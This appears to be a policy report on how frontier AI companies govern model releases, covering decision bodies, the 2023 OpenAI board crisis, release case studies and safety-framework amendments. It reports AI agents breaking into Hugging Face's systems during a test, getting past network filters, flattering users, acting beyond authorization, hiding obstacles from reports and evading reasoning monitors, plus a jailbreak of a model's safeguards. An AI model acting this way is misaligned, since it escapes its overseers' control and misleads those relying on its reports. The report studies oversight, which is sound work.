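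The word "broadly" limits this power, since a release to selected customers might not count. It is also unclear who would have to approve a release. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of bodies that could approve a response to a dangerous capability, but didn't assign the job to any one of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique on Substack, calls the governance section added in April 2026 "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. This criticism seems fair, because someone who thinks Google released a dangerous model too early can't easily find out who sat on the responsible forum or how they voted.

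### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, internal and outside researchers contribute to a risk assessment, which senior decision-makers then review. Meta would withhold a model it rated high risk and stop developing one it rated critical, unless it could reduce the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the board could not block his decisions for long.

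Microsoft's framework, from the same month, describes the last step in more detail. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a written recommendation, which they approve or reject. To recommend deployment, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now belongs to his company SpaceX, assigns each type of risk to a "risk owner" under its framework of August 2025. The framework creates no independent committee to approve a release. SpaceX's own stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, as The Straits Times observed, so a risk owner who wanted to stop a launch would probably have to persuade him.

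| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overturn the decision | What happens on disagreement | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff, sometimes with outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Safety and Security Committee; board | The chief executive's view prevails unless directors step in | System card |
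| Anthropic | Internal experts | Internal reviewers, usually with outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Trust by replacing directors. Both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | No set procedure if the two deciders split | System card; Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Model and safety teams | Safety councils | Launch Review forum; a governance body for safety cases | Presumably Google's senior management | Presumably goes to senior management | Model card; reports on some framework tests |
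| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Internal experts | Senior decision-makers | Chief executive | Chief executive can settle it | Model documentation |
| Microsoft | Model teams | Staff who write the deployment case | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Chief executive; board | Executive officers decide | Information on capabilities and limits |
| xAI | Testing staff | Risk owners | Management | Musk | Musk can settle it | Model card |

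### What makes a veto effective

A reviewer whom the chief executive can replace has good reason to avoid conflict with them. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are company leaders with other jobs and careers to protect. Its one-year terms were meant to combine experience with fresh views, but they also let the company replace a difficult chair without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's council chairs are insiders too. Being insiders doesn't make them timid, and a respected founder can do more to stop a launch from within than an outsider with a better title.

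Anthropic's trustees are much better protected from the chief executive. Under the original design, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without their consent. The trustees' expertise is uneven. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, who joined later, chaired the U.S. Federal Reserve. When Bernanke was appointed, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. He is an expert judge of economic forecasts, but he would need help to tell whether a test for dangerous biological capabilities had missed something.

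Some sceptics doubt that the Trust would act at all. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor disputed a claim they attributed to Anthropic's general counsel about what the board may legally do when the mission conflicts with shareholders' interests. The contributor argued that a public benefit corporation's board could dismiss the chief executive for the public good, even at great cost to shareholders, and win in court if it had followed a reasonable process. They took the counsel's more cautious reading as a sign that the Trust would not be much of a check. That reading is weak evidence about the trustees, who can get their own legal advice, but better evidence about what company lawyers would tell directors during a dispute.

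Executives also control the timetable at all these companies. A board committee that receives a report on Thursday for a Monday launch has a formal veto but little time to use it well. Its members would have to trust management or halt a product on a suspicion. Control of the timetable can also help safety. In November 2026 Amodei put off training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the decision. A chief executive with that discretion can also decide that a six-week delay is too long.

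Directors may also miss flaws in a test if they don't see the raw results. Suppose a report to directors gives a model's success rate on a hacking test as 10%. A tester who has read the transcripts may know that most of the failures came from a broken tool, and that the model would otherwise have succeeded. The directors won't know to ask about the tool unless someone mentions it. OpenAI's committee has this problem because it relies on management's briefings. The attorneys general improved on this by letting the committee's chair observe the company's board meetings, but the board also relies on what managers choose to present.

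Anthropic spreads its written assessments more widely. At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and nearly all staff receive a version with few redactions. With that many readers, management would find it hard to hide a serious problem described in the report, though a problem that never reached the report could stay hidden. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The Trust has its own closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where it could state a disagreement, but an annual report is too slow to affect a launch.

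### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. This is the best-known use of a board's formal power at an AI company, though it had little to do with any particular model. The directors had the authority to remove him. Investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on it.

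By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

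The directors had a formal power that nobody could override, but they still lost within five days. OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, who could move to Microsoft almost at once, so the employees and Microsoft together could effectively veto the dismissal. The directors also explained very little in public. A detailed account of what Altman had done might have kept more employees on their side, or at least made some hesitate before signing.

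The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a failed attempt to block a dangerous release. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

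Stopping one release is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive. Employees who would resign over Altman's removal might complain about a two-month delay but keep working. The power to halt a release, which the attorneys general later secured, may therefore be easier to use than the power of dismissal, provided that the committee learns of a danger before the launch. Anthropic's Trust is more like the 2023 board, since its main power outside the marginal-risk cases is to replace directors. It would face seven founders who hold a majority of the other votes and, very likely, a loyal staff.

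### One accountable executive or independent directors

One argument for a single decision-maker is that it makes responsibility clear. If Altman approves a model that helps someone attack a hospital, everyone knows whose decision it was, whereas the members of a fifteen-person forum could each say that the others seemed satisfied. A chief executive also works on the subject every day and can stop a launch within an hour, while directors may need several days to meet and catch up. OpenAI's framework reflects some of this reasoning by allowing leadership to act without waiting for the safety group.

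Anthropic also warns in its policy that if one developer pauses while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. If so, whether to hold a model back depends partly on what competitors are about to do, which executives usually know better than outside directors. In its filing, the company similarly called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But the argument about competition can justify almost any release, because executives who believe their own company is the responsible one will usually find a reason why it should stay ahead.

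Critics reply that a chief executive has too much to gain from a launch to judge its dangers alone. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and Amodei describes a commercial race to the bottom as "very real", though he thinks good examples can counteract it. Independent directors have less money and reputation at stake in any one model. They can also protect an employee who brings bad news, because the employee's manager can't dismiss a director.

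The Straits Times gives an example from outside AI safety. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue for years. Zuckerberg's voting control made it easy for the company to ignore them. But shareholders are an imperfect substitute for independent directors, because they have a financial reason to object only when they expect the harm to cost the company money.

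Toner and McCauley, both former independent directors of OpenAI, drew a more pessimistic lesson from their time on its board. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for government regulation. Their argument implied that having independent directors is not enough. They had recently lost a fight with the chief executive, which may have influenced their view, but they also knew better than most how little a board can do when staff and investors side with management.

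Independent directors may also be less able to judge the evidence. Narasimhan runs a drug company, and a part-time committee of two can't check an evaluation without help. The strongest version of the critics' proposal would give such a committee its own technical staff and direct access to the testers. Its members could then disagree with the chief executive about what the evidence means, not only about how far to trust the briefing. That would be excessive for routine models, which the chief executive could reasonably decide on alone. It would be justified for a model that might cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, because a few days of the directors' time is a small burden compared with the harm the model could do.

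## Release decisions in practice, 2022 to 2026

Eight release decisions, five involving OpenAI's models and three involving Anthropic's, have enough of a public record to compare with the written procedures. The companies' reports usually describe the test results and the outcome but seldom identify who decided. Most of the evidence about bypassed or rushed reviews comes from former employees and journalists.

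### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without seeking the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

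It is unclear who at Microsoft approved the test. The company first denied that it had used any OpenAI model in India, but later confirmed that it had run an early version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval. This confirmation makes Kokotajlo's second-hand account much stronger. OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long directors' meeting at which Sam Altman had not brought it up.

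The safety board's agreement was formally required, but Microsoft ran both the search engine and the servers, so it could start a test without anyone else's help.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI's testers rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for the other risks they tested, including hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to release any model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, so GPT-4o qualified for release.

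OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a launch date of May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that the safety tests had to fit into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One OpenAI tester told the paper anonymously that they had finished the tests but the timetable was too tight.

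The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasion. The system card, which OpenAI published in August, three months after the launch, rated persuasion risk as Medium. The two accounts conflict, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to say whether a longer review would have changed the result. Management weakened the testers' review by leaving them little time to find a reason to stop the launch, though nobody seems to have overruled them.

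### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, an OpenAI update made the same model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or in distress. Most of what is known about this comes from an unusually frank account the company published in May 2025.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no data to support their concern. OpenAI says that it weighed this concern against the favourable metrics and was wrong to launch anyway, but it does not identify who made the decision.

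OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. By the evening of April 27 it was changing the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the old version. Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will favor it both when they rate responses and when a test asks which version they prefer.

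OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. Its Preparedness Framework had not helped because it dealt with catastrophic dangers, and flattery didn't come near any of its capability thresholds.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's testers could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerned significant help to people with only a basic technical background. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to the threshold to dismiss.

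Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections it had never used. Under its policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company added systems that monitor conversations for dangerous biological questions, and made its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. It called the step precautionary and said it might drop the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

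Anthropic also weakened one part of the measure eight days before the launch, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. The change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, though a company can have good reasons for excluding insiders, who are very hard to guard against. Both the safeguards and the change appear in Anthropic's own documents.

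### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover serious flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale and instead gave selected companies access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. MacRumors (2026) lists Apple among the partners and attributes the restricted access to the model's potential to exploit the flaws it finds.

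According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The two officials who decide other releases presumably made this decision too. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff began using an early version widely, which it had not done for earlier models.

Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which gained publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell. But the restriction had a real cost, because the company turned away every customer outside the programme.

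### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an attempt to sell similar abilities to the public while blocking dangerous uses. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on these protections in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin.

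Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government applied export controls to both models on June 12. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Commerce Department.

The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, until June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

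Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It repeated the Amazon work with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a different model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other laboratories can repeat this kind of test.

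The company also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. CAISI is part of the department that issued the directive, but its researchers may have reached that view only after June 12.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

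Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could learn the technique

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work. With an agreed scale, the government and the company might have settled that point before the shutdown instead of during it.

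In this episode, the wording of Executive Order 14409 did little to limit the government. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days after President Trump signed it, his administration used a different power to stop a release. On June 26 it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which came close to licensing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, while Fable 5 was still offline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had planned wide access but, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched the government take a rival's main product off the market, and a limited preview of a few weeks must have seemed a minor concession by comparison.

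### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model took part, but Astra, which OpenAI was still developing, did not. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Its research environment had weaker safeguards, even though it contained more capable models.

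OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider system that covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

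OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to persuade an executive first. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which gives managers a constant reason to want less of it.

After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this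 might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for similar reasons, but OpenAI also slowed development.

The incident and the Astra finding led to separate pauses that overlapped:

| Work that OpenAI paused | Main stated reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Case by case; many workloads were still waiting on August 18 |
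| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Securing research environments and extending monitoring | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Higher safety and security requirements for training | August 28 |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new controls | Possible Critical hacking ability | As each workload met the controls |

Accounts differ on how much the two-week pause covered. OpenAI refers to "certain frontier training", while Deepa Seetharaman reported on September 1 that the company had paused much of its model development. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. This is believable for the controls on Astra, but OpenAI itself says the incident prompted the pause.

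OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the model's Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

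OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also recreated the conditions of the July incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and adding tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

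A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

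On September 3, OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Advanced hacking work remained limited to a small group of testers. In its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI describes each decision as its own and names no committee or executive. Under its framework, the decision would have fallen to Altman or his designate.

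### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1, an improved Astra, in October, but held it back in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. An agent with both faults is especially troublesome because it may do something nobody asked for and then describe its work misleadingly. OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

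At about the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past network filters on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. Bloomberg reported that training resumed only after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. The July incident had already led to tighter network controls, so either those controls had gaps or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

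GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, but warns that the headline omits which model it was compared with.

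OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 in September, partly because of how the model reported its work. Seven weeks later, in November, it released GPT-6.2, which did worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, which would make GPT-6.2 an improvement, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault close to the one it had refused earlier. Outsiders can't tell which, because the published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. Commercial pressure may have contributed, since the release came two days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, but this evidence is circumstantial.

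OpenAI also added restrictions to GPT-6.2. It strengthened containment during internal training and testing, and limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller group of approved users. These measures address misuse and unauthorised actions but do little for an ordinary customer who receives a misleading report. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The blogger thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

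### Which evidence moved decisions

Uncertain evidence was enough to change a release when a rule for handling it already existed. When Anthropic acted in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026, each had not ruled out that its model was over the threshold, though neither had proved it. Each company's policy or practice treated that uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards. The expert testers of the April 2025 update also had uncertain evidence, but no rule covered it, and favourable numbers outweighed it.

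Demonstrations were particularly persuasive. A working attack on a hardened browser is hard to explain away, whereas a high benchmark score can mean that the model has seen the answers. But a demonstration can also convince people of more than it proves. The Amazon researchers' single piece of exploit code contributed to the shutdown of Fable 5 within three days of its launch, and Anthropic established only afterwards that much weaker models could write it too. Reviewers who see a frightening result need to ask whether an older model would have produced it.

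OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 suggests that the company now gives complaints about behaviour more weight than it did in April 2025. Its release of GPT-6.2 makes that conclusion weaker than it seemed in September.

### Restriction and cancellation

Companies restricted models much more readily than they cancelled them. Mythos Preview went to selected partners, GPT-5.6 began with a limited preview, and Astra reached the public with its most dangerous abilities held back. Unlike cancellation, a restricted release lets a company earn money from the model and learn from its use, and it gives the executives who wanted the launch most of what they wanted.

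OpenAI lost little by canceling GPT-6.1 because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and customers waited only seven weeks for the next version. OpenAI also deactivated the model that took part in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026), but that model was unreleased and had no customers. OpenAI also had little to lose in a case outside frontier safety. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI had indefinitely halted its "adult mode", which it had treated as a side project, to study how intimate conversations with AI affect people. We can't tell from these cases whether a company would cancel a flagship model that it had no way to replace.

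A company can easily restrict a model to certain users only if it can tell them apart. In June 2026, Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans, so an order that covered only some users cut off access for all of them. Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download them and the developer can't withdraw them later. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that when OpenAI was about to release such a model in July 2025, Altman announced a delay for further safety tests and said he did not know how long it would last. It was the model's second delay. OpenAI released the model that August, after checking how dangerous it became when its staff deliberately trained it for harm.

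### Incidents and scheduled reviews

Incidents led to broader changes than scheduled reviews, which normally affect only the model being reviewed. The Hugging Face attack led to rule changes for all of OpenAI's frontier training and testing, and halted some work on models that had not misbehaved. Public complaints likewise led to the April 2025 rollback of an update that had passed its planned tests.

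Scheduled reviews still had a large advantage because they could prompt action before anyone was harmed. Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards and restricted Mythos Preview before release, and OpenAI identified Astra's hacking ability while the model was still in development. It would be unfair to judge reviews only by how dramatic their effects were.

The two are also difficult to separate in the Astra case. OpenAI's staff judged the model a few weeks after the company's agents had attacked another firm, and may well have interpreted the results more cautiously than they would have in June. The attack began during a test of hacking ability, so the test created the danger it was meant to reveal, and more testing would not have helped without better isolation.

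### The decisions that never become public

These eight cases are a poor sample of all release decisions. Outsiders will probably hear nothing if a safety committee persuades an executive to drop an unannounced model, or if an executive overrules the committee and no harm follows. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack without ever naming it, and few people outside the company would know it had existed if it had not helped to break into another company's computers.

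The sources are also biased in opposite directions. Companies have good reason to publicise a careful restriction, while former employees are more likely to talk about a review that management ignored. All eight cases come from two developers, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had similar disputes that stayed private. It would therefore be a mistake to use these cases to estimate how often internal review works.

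It is not known whether the public record understates or overstates the strength of internal review. Review would be much stronger than it looks if there were five undisclosed refusals for every public restriction, and much weaker if there were five undisclosed overrides instead. The public record would be the same in either case.

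## Who can change a company's safety rules

Reviewers inside an AI company compare a model with a written standard, so their power depends partly on who can rewrite that standard. Suppose a company's rules bar it from releasing a model until the model's safeguards pass a certain test, and the safeguards fail. If only the board can change the rules, the launch is blocked until the safeguards pass or the board acts, whereas a chief executive who can lower the pass mark that afternoon can treat the test result as advice.

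### How companies amend their frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though management doesn't normally need such approval to release a model. The directors can overrule the Trust on an amendment, but they may hesitate because the Trust elects most of them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. Outsiders may therefore first see a weaker rule on the day it starts to apply.

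OpenAI uses the same process to amend its safety rules as it does to approve releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. The chief executive can therefore adopt a change that the advisers opposed, unless directors step in. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, staff discuss possible improvements every six months, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them, and Microsoft publishes them "where appropriate". Google DeepMind expects to revise its framework as it learns more, but outsiders can't easily tell which of its councils would have to agree.

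Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Many of the revisions fix problems, but an employee who wants to hold the company to a promise must first check that the current version still includes it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

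| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Specific requirements for each AI Safety Level | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Planned safety work | Safeguards that had to be ready before a threshold | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as "hard commitments" |
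| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports covering all publicly deployed models, some with outside review |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and its own protections are worse than theirs.

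"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but could not dramatically speed up AI research, would trigger neither promise. For that danger, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the set it first used for Claude Opus 4, applied to more kinds of use.

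Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid.

Anthropic dropped the pledge just as its models were approaching one of its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. The timing invites suspicion but doesn't prove a bad motive, because a threshold that nobody can measure reliably is also a poor trigger for a compulsory pause.

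Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told TIME in February 2026 that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which, without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would cause alarm. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports partly address this concern, since they must cover absolute risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but a report can describe a rising danger without requiring anyone to stop.

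In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This adds little protection, because a company can do that without a policy. An officer who could once have said that the policy required a delay must now persuade the chief executive that a delay is wise.

Later amendments have also affected how the remaining promises work. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Neither of the promises to delay would apply in that case. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define. It also reduced the required readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees,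 citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. As a result, fewer people can now check management's reasoning in full.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was Medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was High or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these scores with the current High and Critical thresholds for capability and a separate judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI can now sell a model with High capability, but this is a smaller concession than it sounds because the old scores already took safeguards into account.

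The new framework also had a clause for cases where a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the competitor has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
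- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for reducing those safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival could also mean very little if the rival is careless, and if two companies had such a clause, each could cite the other's last reduction to justify its own. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition because journalists and officials can react to it.

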